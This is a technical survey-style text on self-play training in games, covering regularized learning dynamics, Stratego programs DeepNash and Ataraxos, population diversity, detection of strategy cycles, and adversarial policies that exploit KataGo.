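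Zhang and colleagues' paper on experience replay uses a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which Paper wins six points from Rock and every other win is worth one. At equilibrium, players choose Rock and Paper an eighth of the time each and Scissors three quarters of the time. With η = 0.1, the replicator equation settles at 10.5% Rock, 15.0% Paper and 74.6% Scissors, where a best-responding opponent wins 0.045 points per game. The η bonus helps both rare moves, but Rock loses six points each time it meets Paper, so the increase in Paper leaves Rock rarer than at equilibrium.

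With η = 1, the resting point is 7.6% Rock, 37.3% Paper and 55.1% Scissors, and its exploitability is 0.30. With η = 0.01, exploitability is only about 0.005, but the policy takes about ten times as long to settle as with η = 0.1. Game theorists call such a resting point a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favors the better moves but still sometimes plays the worse ones.

### Mutation terms

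Another way to keep rare strategies alive comes from evolutionary biology. The replicator-mutator equation adds a term M(c − x) to the growth of each strategy's share x, where c is a fixed target share and M is the mutation rate. This term increases the growth of a share that is below its target and reduces it when the share is above.

Near the center of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a mutation rate of 0.1 towards the even mix damps the cycle exactly as fast as an entropy bonus of 0.1. In the uneven game, it also shifts the resting point by a similar amount, and exploitability there is 0.055. Unlike the entropy bonus, mutation can bring back a strategy whose share has fallen to zero.

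Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, added this term to Cross's learning rule, in which a player learns only from the reward for the move it just made. They proved that in two-player zero-sum games, with suitable mutation rates and step sizes, the policy keeps returning to within any chosen distance of the equilibrium. It may move away between returns because the rewards are random samples. Less mutation brings the resting point closer to the equilibrium, but the policy takes longer to reach that point.

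Bauer and colleagues tested their mutation rule against three more complicated rules on versions of rock-paper-scissors with three, five and nine moves. All four came close to the equilibrium with three moves. With nine, only the mutation rule did so reliably, after about 900,000 rounds. They caution that the other rules might work with different settings, but there is no theory to guide the search for those settings. In a three-player version of matching pennies, all four rules failed and seemed to settle into a cycle, so damping that works for two players may not work for three.

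### DeepNash and its moving reference

A developer can remove the shift in the resting point by changing what the penalty pulls towards. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) penalizes a policy for differing from a reference policy. It lowers the reward for a move by η ln(x/r), where x is the move's current probability and r is its probability under the reference. R-NaD adds the same amount to the opponent's reward, so the game stays zero-sum. When the policy comes to rest, it becomes the new reference, and training starts again.

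The table applies this procedure to the uneven game with η = 0.1, starting from the even mix as the reference.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 15.0% | 74.6% | 0.045 |
| 2 | 12.2% | 12.3% | 75.4% | 0.015 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 0.002 |

The penalty is as strong in the third round as in the first, but it pulls towards a policy that is almost at equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games each round reduces the KL divergence from equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new resting point and the old one. The resting points therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that each round runs until the policy has settled.

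Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) used the method to train DeepMind's program DeepNash in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player holds one of only 1,326 possible pairs of cards, so the search methods that work in poker are impractical in Stratego.

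DeepNash learned by self-play, without human games, and chose its moves without search. Training updated its policy with Neural Replicator Dynamics and, after a fixed number of steps, made the current policy the next reference policy. The switch from one reference to the next was gradual, to avoid a sudden change in rewards.

The softmax function gives every move a probability above zero, so DeepNash's network occasionally played very bad moves. Perolat and colleagues removed the least likely moves during a final stage of training and filtered out remaining errors during play. DeepNash then won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon, where it reached third place in the rankings.

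### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) controls the strength of the penalty and the size of the update in a single rule. As Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the new policy π maximizes

expected score − η KL(π, ρ) − (1/α) KL(π, current policy).

The first penalty pulls the policy towards a reference ρ, called the magnet. The second keeps it close to its current version, so a large α allows large updates. In a game with one situation, the solution is to multiply each move's current probability by ρ^(αη) e^(αq), where q is the move's score, raise the result to the power 1/(1 + αη), and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

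Sokota and colleagues proved that the policies converge if α is at most η/L², where L is the largest payoff in the game. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, L is 1, so a penalty of 0.1 allows a step size of up to 0.1. The KL divergence from the resting point then shrinks by at least about 1% per update. This limit is stricter than the 0.58 calculated above because it guarantees convergence from any mixed starting point, not just from points near the center.

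Like the entropy bonus, MMD with a fixed even magnet generally stops short of the Nash equilibrium. To address this, developers can weaken the penalty over time or let the magnet trail behind the policy. In four small games, including two forms of poker, both versions did about as well as counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving such games, but an improved version of that method did best. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known proof of convergence for either change to MMD.

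Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks on two larger board games with hidden moves. To estimate exploitability, they trained an opponent against each finished network for 10 million steps. Networks trained with MMD were much less exploitable than those trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, which did not reliably improve with more training. However, they tuned the settings for MMD but used the defaults for PPO.

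*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) calculates exact exploitability in games with millions of distinguishable situations and finds that PSRO, R-NaD and two other specialized methods do not outperform the simpler methods MMD, PPO and a relative of PPO. All three simpler methods raise the expected score, regularize the policy and limit the size of each update. A developer may therefore gain more from tuning the regularization penalty and step size of a standard method than from adopting a specialized one.

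### How Ataraxos balances penalty and step size

A weak penalty makes the resting point more accurate but learning very slow. Suppose that in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the step size for each penalty is half the largest one that converges. The distance from equilibrium then halves in about 47 updates with a penalty of 0.1, and in about 4,600 with a penalty of 0.01.

It therefore makes sense to start with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduce both together. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos, another Stratego program, this way. Early in training, the large updates brought rapid progress and the strong penalty kept the policy from cycling. Later, the weaker penalty distorted the policy less and the smaller updates kept training stable.

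Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. An entropy bonus keeps the arrangements varied, and a KL penalty pulls the moves towards a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then moves it at random. Reducing these terms too slowly kept the program from reaching its full strength. When they were reduced too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its entropy collapsed. It then had little variety left to learn from and was often easy to exploit.

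Ataraxos also searches during play. A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under many such predictions. It then uses the results for one more MMD update, which applies only to the current decision. In tests, search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, but search without the penalty for departing from the trained network lowered it to 1,733. Without that penalty, the search chose moves that exploited the network's own quirks, which other opponents did not share.

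### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks, and the program won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Sokota and colleagues had told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and use it again in later games. They also paid him extra for wins and draws.

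This was a harder test than DeepNash had faced. Sokota and colleagues point out that by 2022 most of Gravon's players had left the site, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including one to Niemeijer.

The final training run for Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, whereas Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. Ataraxos also needed far fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion. The savings came partly from a much faster game simulator, so better damping cannot explain all of them. When the researchers stopped reducing the penalty or the step size during training, performance changed substantially, but they did not retune the other settings to compensate.

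The same approach worked in other games. In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the program won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players. Niemeijer played two of these series, losing by 26 games to 21 against the network without search and then by 31 to 14 against the full program, although he had already seen how it arranged its pieces. Ataraxos also beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, and set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi. MMD's proof does not cover the last two games, because neither is a two-player zero-sum game.

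These matches show that Ataraxos is very strong, but they do not measure its exploitability, which depends on the best possible reply to its strategy. Niemeijer could test only a few ideas in 20 games, whereas an adversary trained against a fixed copy of the program could play millions. His defeat therefore puts no upper limit on how much such an adversary could win. Perolat and colleagues describe even estimating the best reply during training as intractable in Stratego, so calculating it exactly is not an option.

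### Why a population may still help

Regularization preserves individual moves, but a strategy may require a long series of coordinated moves. If an unusual attack takes ten moves in a row and the policy plays each with 10% probability, it will complete the attack about once in ten billion attempts. A separate policy that specializes in the attack can play it every time.

This is the main argument for rewarding difference within a population. The developer must then decide what counts as different, and the available measures can give conflicting results.

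### Difference in results

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, by Balduzzi and colleagues, measures a population's diversity by which policies beat which others. It finds the equilibrium mixture of the stored policies. For each pair in which one policy beats the other, it multiplies their weights in that mixture by the size of the win. The sum of these products is the population's effective diversity.

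A population of Rock, Paper and Scissors has three winning pairs, each contributing 1/3 × 1/3 × 1, so its effective diversity is 1/3. Adding a second copy of Rock leaves this unchanged, because the two copies share Rock's equilibrium weight. If one policy beats all the others, it gets all the weight and effective diversity is zero, however varied the losers are.

The paper's training method, the rectified Nash response, builds on each policy's strengths. For every policy with some weight in the equilibrium, it trains a new policy only against the opponents that the original beats or draws with. A specialist in beating Scissors then gets better at that, without having to become a mediocre all-round player.

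Ignoring losses can also keep a population from finding a better strategy. Suppose a fourth move wins 0.4 points from each of Rock, Paper and Scissors. It is the best reply to their even mix, so ordinary PSRO would find it at once. But a policy descended from Rock trains only against Rock and Scissors, where Rock averages 0.5 points and the new move averages 0.4. Policies descended from Paper and Scissors have the same problem, so none of them ever learns the new move.

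### Difference in behavior

Policy-space diversity compares what policies do, rather than how they score. It measures how far a new policy is from the closest mixture of the stored ones, and training rewards both a high score and a large distance. If the population contains Rock and Paper, adding Scissors increases diversity, but adding a policy that plays Rock and Paper half the time each does not, because the population can already produce that policy by mixing.

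Adding a policy widens the choice of mixtures, so the least exploitable mixture cannot get worse, but it may not improve. With only Rock and Paper, the least exploitable mixture is one third Rock and two thirds Paper, with an exploitability of 1/3. Adding Scissors lowers this to zero. Adding a move that always forfeits leaves it at 1/3, even though forfeiting is as far from the existing mixtures as Scissors. The score normally rules out such a move, but if the reward for distance is too large, training will favor policies that are different without being useful.

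Quality-diversity archives let the developer choose which differences between policies to preserve. For a strategy game, these could be how early a policy attacks and how many types of unit it builds. If the developer divides each feature into ten ranges, the archive has 100 cells, and each cell keeps only the best policy with that combination of features. The program changes a stored policy slightly, tests the result, and keeps it if it scores higher than any previous policy in its cell. A slow, defensive policy can therefore survive even if an aggressive one scores higher, and later changes may turn it into a stronger policy.

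In self-play, the archive's records go out of date as opponents improve, and retesting 100 policies for 400 games each takes 40,000 games. The archive's usefulness also depends on its features. If they describe something that hardly affects the result, such as which side of a symmetrical board a player attacks first, the archive fills with copies of the same strategy.

### When difference is useless

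In a game where the stronger player always wins, adding weak policies does not improve the best mixture, however much they differ from one another, and training against them may waste most of the games. A developer can check a new policy by adding it to the payoff table and recalculating the equilibrium. If the policy gets no weight, the population did not need it as a player.

The new opponent may still be useful, because the main policy can forget how to stop an attack it no longer faces. A more direct test is to train two copies of the main policy for the same number of games, one with the new opponent and one without, and compare how much a newly trained adversary can win against each.

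## Telling real progress from going in circles

Suppose a developer saves three generations of a self-play model. Generation 2 beats generation 1 in 60% of games, and generation 3 beats generation 2 in 60% of games. With enough games, both would pass a promotion gate. But despite these two apparent improvements, generation 3 wins only 40% of its games against generation 1, the model that training started from.

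### How Elo ratings hide a cycle

Elo ratings, a standard measure of strength in chess and Go, give each player a single number. A player rated D points above an opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. If each generation beats the previous one in 60% of games, and the developer rates it only on that match, generation 3 ends up about 141 points above generation 1. The formula then predicts that generation 3 beats generation 1 in 69% of games, but it actually wins only 40%.

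The error grows with the length of the run. If the same three policies kept replacing each other in turn, each beating the one before it 60% of the time, the chart would show a gain of almost 7,000 points after 100 generations, even though generation 100 would be an exact copy of generation 1.

Fitting the Elo ratings to all three matches at once removes the false rise in ratings. Each generation wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating, but the Elo formula then predicts 50% for every match and is wrong by ten percentage points each time. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* classifies Elo as a model of monotonic games, where each player has one number and the difference between two players' numbers determines the odds. No three numbers can put generation 2 above 1, 3 above 2 and 1 above 3.

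### Playing every generation against every other

The developer can find the cycle by playing all the saved generations against each other. Cliff and Miller (1995), in *Tracking the Red Queen*, used comparisons with ancestral opponents to study simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved together. Scores between pursuers and evaders can stay flat whether both sides are improving or going in circles. Playing the current pursuers against much older evaders helps tell the two cases apart.

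For the three generations in the example, the full table is:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | – | 40% | 60% |
| Generation 2 | 60% | – | 40% |
| Generation 3 | 40% | 60% | – |

Each row shows a generation's results against older generations to the left of the diagonal and against newer ones to the right. With steady progress, every entry on the left would be above 50% and every entry on the right below it. The bottom left corner breaks this pattern. A generation that lost to all the others, old and new, would be a setback and not part of a cycle.

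In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues made such tables for a ten-round game of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds. They trained one policy under each of several rules for choosing opponents, saved 100 checkpoints from each run, and played 30 games for each table entry.

When the policy trained only against its latest version, each checkpoint beat the one just before it and lost to the one just after. Between checkpoints further apart, wins and losses alternated. A policy that trained against the newer half of its history tended to beat that half but lost to checkpoints just outside it. The policy that trained against its full history came close to the ideal table. PSRO, which weights old opponents by an equilibrium, also showed a positive trend, but its checkpoints after the 37th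 lost to those from the 20th to the 26th.

With uniform sampling from a growing history, the policy plays early checkpoints more often in total because they have been available longer. Hernandez and colleagues tried to correct this by giving later checkpoints more weight, but the policy went back to cycling. They took each table from a single training run, though they describe the behavior as representative of many runs.

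With 30 games per entry, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so two equal players could easily produce an entry of 40%. Three equally strong players have a one in four chance of forming a cycle through luck alone. The developer should therefore look for whole blocks of entries on the wrong side of 50%, or replay the suspicious pairs. With 400 games, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and a result of 40% is hard to explain by luck.

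A program can count the three-way cycles in a large table, though longer cycles are much harder to count. The program writes 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and 0 elsewhere, then cubes this matrix. As Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, each diagonal entry of the cube is the number of three-way cycles that pass through the corresponding policy.

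A table that shows no cycle is weaker evidence than one that does. If the developer had saved only generations 1 and 2, the table would have shown steady progress. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* notes that a policy that seems dominated may always belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

### Separating strength from cycles

Most games mix the two kinds of relation, so it helps to know how much of a table each one explains. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive game, the result of a match is the difference between the two policies' ratings. In the cyclic game, every policy's results average to zero over all opponents.

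Splitting a table of win rates into transitive and cyclic parts starts with subtracting 50 from each win rate, so that 60% becomes +10 and 40% becomes −10. A policy's rating is the average of its results against every policy in the table, with its match against itself counted as zero. The transitive part of each match is the difference between the two policies' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

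In the example, generation 1 scores −10 against generation 2 and +10 against generation 3, which averages zero. The other two generations also average zero. The transitive part is therefore zero in every match, and the whole table is cyclic. The result would be different if generation 3 had done better against generation 1:

| Generation 3's win rate against generation 1 | Transitive gain per generation | Cyclic part of each match |
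|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 points | 0 points |
| 55% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 40% | 0 points | 10 points |

Generation 2 beats generation 1 and generation 3 beats generation 2 by the same margin in every row of this table. A promotion gate would use only those two results, which are not enough to determine how much of the gain is real.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, uses the same formula and proves that the split is unique. If two sets of ratings both leave a remainder that averages zero for every policy, averaging over all opponents shows that the two sets differ only by a constant, which cancels when one rating is subtracted from another.

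The split is unique only for a fixed way of averaging. If the developer had saved generation 1 twice, results against it would count double, giving generation 2 a rating of +2.5 and generation 3 a rating of −2.5. Generation 2 would then appear five points stronger than generation 3, although no policy had changed. A run that saves many similar checkpoints during one phase has the same problem.

The method above can also find a cycle where none exists, because win rates cannot keep rising in equal steps as they approach 100%. Suppose Elo's formula describes a game perfectly and each generation beats the last 90% of the time. Generation 3 then beats generation 1 in 98.8% of games. This game has no cycle, but the method finds a cyclic part of about 10 percentage points. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the win rate removes this false signal.

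If the cyclic part is large, a developer may want to compare whole populations instead of single policies. Relative population performance is the average result between two training runs when each plays the best mixture of its own saved policies. A run that saved Rock, Paper and Scissors beats a run that saved only Rock and Paper by a third of a point per game. However, any two runs that can each play the equilibrium score zero against each other, even if one is much better at exploiting a weak opponent.

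### Opponents from outside the run

A fixed outside opponent gives a measure of progress that does not depend on the learner's other generations. In a transitive game, any single opponent would be enough, because switching to another would raise or lower every generation's score by the same amount.

In a cyclic game, the choice of opponent can determine which generation looks best. Against generation 1, generations 1, 2 and 3 score 50%, 60% and 40%, so generation 2 looks best. Against generation 2, they score 40%, 50% and 60%, so generation 3 looks best. Against generation 3, generation 1 looks best.

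It is therefore safer to use many outside opponents with different styles and to keep them out of training. Hernandez and colleagues caution that a fixed set of opponents represents all possible opponents only if its members beat most other opponents, and that researchers rarely justify this assumption. A new game may have no outside opponents.

An outside opponent also stops being a useful measure once the learner is far stronger. By Elo's formula, a learner 800 points above the opponent should win 396 of 400 games, and a learner 1,000 points above should win about 399. A 400-game match therefore could not reliably detect that 200-point gain.

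### Why strong players may cycle less

AlphaZero succeeded using only its latest network, which would be puzzling if cycles were equally common at every level of play. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy share a common shape, like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where many styles of play have different strengths and weaknesses. It narrows towards the best strategies, where skill matters more than style, and also towards the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

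"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain enormous cycles among strategies at middle levels of skill. In Go, for example, a set of strategies can begin by placing stones in an order that encodes each player's identity. Once the players have identified each other, they look up who is supposed to win in a shared table and play to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Half of a Go board has room to send about 1,000 bits this way, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even tic-tac-toe has room for 47 strategies with any pattern of results.

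No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof does not show that cycles disappear near the top. To test whether they do, Czarnecki and colleagues ran experiments on nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on both 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each of the eight board games, they collected about 1,000 players, mostly search programs that looked different numbers of moves ahead, including some designed to lose. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from AlphaStar's league.

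They measured width with Nash clustering, which finds the equilibrium mixture of all the players, puts every player with some weight in that mixture into the top cluster, removes those players, and repeats with the rest. The three generations in the running example would form one cluster, while three generations that steadily improved would each form their own. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middle skill levels and smaller at low and high ones.

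The evidence has several weaknesses. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so 1,000 players are a tiny sample. Programs that search deeply may also tend to agree on the best moves, which could make the top look narrow even if it isn't. Czarnecki and colleagues partly address this with a calculation for tic-tac-toe that does not depend on sampling. The longest cycle they can prove exists gets shorter quickly as players search deeper, but this is only a lower bound, so there could be longer cycles.

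StarCraft's bottom half is also misleading. AlphaStar's early agents were not trained to lose, but they look as if they were because later agents trained to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues say the result shows the shape of AlphaStar's league rather than of StarCraft itself.

Some games do not have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide their forces among several fields, the clusters keep growing as skill increases, because a strong player must keep the opponent guessing about which field gets which force. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, looks similar. Of the nine spinning tops, only StarCraft has hidden information, so there is little assurance that the account applies to poker or Stratego.

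### How large a population needs to be

The spinning top may explain why some training runs need many opponents and others need only one. Suppose Rock, Paper and Scissors all lose to some better strategy. A program that keeps one policy and replaces it with any policy that beats it can cycle from Rock to Paper to Scissors forever. If it keeps all three and accepts only a policy that beats them all, it can't return to any of the three, so the next policy it accepts must be better.

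Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general result for games that divide into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Progress is certain if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through. Training needs fewer policies once it has passed the middle layers.

They tested this on the players they had collected. A simulated learner started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. With populations above a critical size, which differed between games, the learner reached the strongest player in almost every experiment. A single policy was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one.

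Search, or a network that first learned to imitate human games, can let training start higher up the spinning top, at skill levels where fewer strategies beat each other in cycles. This would fit AlphaZero, which chose its moves by search and trained without playing earlier versions of itself. Czarnecki and colleagues use this reasoning to place several well-known systems on the spinning top, but they assume that the spinning-top hypothesis is true, so the exercise does not test it.

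A developer cannot look up the critical size, because finding the widest layer requires going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. The developer can instead enlarge the population when the table of generations shows cycles and reduce it when the newest policy consistently beats all the others.

### How coevolution stalls

Training can also stall without going in circles. Watson and Pollack (2001) studied such failures in games so simple that each player is just a few numbers, which let them compare a player's true quality with its score against current opponents.

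Loss of gradient occurs when one side wins nearly every game. Under Elo's formula, a small gain in skill raises the win rate p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at a 50% win rate and about 0.01 at 99%, so the same improvement raises the win rate only about a twenty-fifth as much. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* gives this as the reason not to train against a much weaker opponent. The formula is symmetric, so a player that loses 99% of its games has the same problem. In the logs, the win rate stays near 0% or 100% while results against outside opponents stay flat. The problem arises mainly when two sides train separately, as Bansal and colleagues' ants did.

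One safeguard is to reject challenges that are far too easy or too hard. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) describes PINSKY, a system that evolves levels of a simple maze game together with the agents that play them. PINSKY discards a new level if a randomly moving agent can win it or if a tree-search program cannot.

Narrow focus means losing skills that the current opponent does not test. The tabulated results for the half-history policy in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment show an example.

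Ficici and Pollack (1998) examined mediocre stable states, in which both sides settle into poor play, in *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning*. These are the hardest failure to recognize because the entries in the table of generations may all be close to 50%, as they are when a run has reached an equilibrium. Distinguishing the two requires a strong opponent from outside the run or an adversary trained to beat the final policy.

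| What is happening | Score against current opponents | Score against old checkpoints | Score against outside opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Near 50% | Above 50%, higher for older ones | Rising |
| Cycling | Near 50% | Alternates with age | Rises and falls, or flat |
| Loss of gradient | Near 0% or 100% | Stops changing | Flat |
| Narrow focus | Near 50% | Good against recent ones, poor against older ones | Flat or falling |
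| Mediocre stable state | Near 50% | Near 50% | Flat and low |

These signs are a guide to what to test next, since a real run can show several of them at once. For example, a policy may improve steadily in one part of the game while cycling in another.

### Hide-and-seek

New behavior alone is poor evidence of progress, since agents cycling through rock, paper and scissors also keep changing strategy. The evidence is more convincing when later strategies depend on earlier ones. In the best-known example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders earned a reward for staying out of the seekers' sight, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers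 could move.

The researchers identified six stages. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. In response, the hiders locked the ramps out of reach. The seekers then learned to "surf" to the shelter by standing on a box and moving it. Finally, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers were released.

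The hiders still needed a shelter after they learned to lock the ramps, so locking ramps added to their earlier skill instead of replacing it. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, each new move is useful only while the previous one is common. But a strategy can build on earlier ones and still be useless in other environments. Box surfing, for example, relied on a quirk of the simulator.

To see what else the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks that tested counting, memory and construction. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had first explored the same objects using a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did better than both groups on three of the five tasks. This mixed result suggests that some skills carried over.

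PINSKY sometimes evolves levels that agents cannot learn to win from scratch but can learn to win after training on other levels. This suggests that the agents learned something necessary from the earlier levels. Dharna and colleagues traced the ancestry of levels and agents and found that agents seldom moved successfully to a very different kind of level, but that these rare moves were crucial to the system's success.

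### Evolving programs in Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, lets researchers test progress against a large set of outside opponents. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share one computer memory. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Each warrior tries to crash the others by overwriting the memory they are about to execute, and the last one running wins.

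In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and revise warriors. The model's weights stayed the same, so only the programs evolved. In each round, the system searched for a warrior that did well against the champions of earlier rounds, which it kept unchanged. The search used a quality-diversity archive that sorted warriors into cells by how many parallel processes they started and how much of the memory they used. Without separate cells, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

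Training against a single opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a new warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of the human-written warriors, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 28% of the human-written ones, so success against the training opponent was a poor guide to general strength.

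They then ran the full system for several rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had not been opponents during the evolution. The share of these that a champion could beat or tie rose over the rounds. One warrior beat 80% of them outright.

This share rose even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion, though these runs contained many cycles. When warriors faced up to ten earlier champions, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77%. Some cycles may be due to chance, because the count treats a narrow win like a wide one. But successive warriors can form cycles among themselves while improving against outside opponents, as expected in a game with both a transitive and a cyclic part.

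Independent runs also came to beat more similar sets of human-written warriors, although their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the separate development of eyes in insects and mammals. The result also fits the spinning-top model, in which there are fewer ways to play as skill increases. The effect was weak and visible only across many runs. On the fitted trend, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

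Within a single run, some slowing down was inevitable because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents, as in fictitious play. This shrinking share does not explain the more interesting finding that runs with different starting points became more alike.

Testing a warrior against all 317 human programs takes a lot of simulation. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could predict 46% of the variation in general strength from the source code alone. Such a model could screen out weak candidates early, though the final test would still require real battles.

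### Robot soccer

In September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced that it had used self-play to train a humanoid robot to play soccer. According to the company's own account, *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the policy played against recent versions of itself in a simulator, with scoring as its only objective. It learned to walk and stand up after a fall, and later to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. The company transferred the policy to a real robot after 140 years of simulated play.

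Walking and getting up are good evidence of progress because gravity, unlike an opponent, does not adapt to the player. The ability to stay upright is useful to a robot against any opponent. Dribbling and tackling are harder to judge, since a new way of dribbling may beat only the latest way of tackling.

Skild AI gives no win rates against older versions or outside opponents, and training against recent versions can cycle. The company could largely settle whether that happened by playing the final policy against checkpoints from throughout the 140 years of training and publishing the full table of results.

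## Testing for narrow strategies with new opponents and partners

Matches between saved generations cannot reveal a weakness that every generation shares. Suppose a Go program and all its earlier generations misjudge a shape that comes up in one self-play game in 100,000. The mistake lowers the program's win rate against them by at most 0.001 percentage points, so its rating hardly changes. But an opponent that has learned to create the shape on purpose could win almost every game.

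Related policies also share conventions. In a cooperative game, two copies of a policy respond correctly to each other's signals because they learned them together, so their high joint score is weak evidence of how well either would play with a partner it has not trained with.

A developer can test a finished policy for hidden weaknesses by training an adversary against it. Pairing the policy with new partners can show whether it relies on conventions that only its training partners share.

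### Training an adversary against KataGo

An adversary is an agent trained only to beat one fixed policy. Like AlphaStar's exploiters, it looks for weaknesses, but its target no longer learns. The adversary's average winnings above the value of the game are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better adversary might win more.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, and the size of its search is measured in visits, the number of lines of play it simulates per move. The network they attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor.

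The adversary trained much as KataGo had, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights.

The researchers started the adversary against an early checkpoint that did not search, so that it could win some games. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it faced a later checkpoint or one that searched more.

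After only 20 GPU-days of training, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It had learned to trick KataGo into passing when the scoring rules gave the adversary more points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against this patched version and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and its prediction often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

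This attack, called cyclic because of the ring, beat unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. More search helped only a little. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Since professionals beat amateurs, these results form a cycle. Under Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top account, such cycles should be rare near the top of a game like Go. Wang and colleagues point out that this one includes both a superhuman program and a player that is hardly competent.

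The attack's success also depends on the target. A version that worked on the latest KataGo network also worked on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explained that the adversary memorizes particular sequences that lead KataGo into the ring, and other programs answer those sequences differently.

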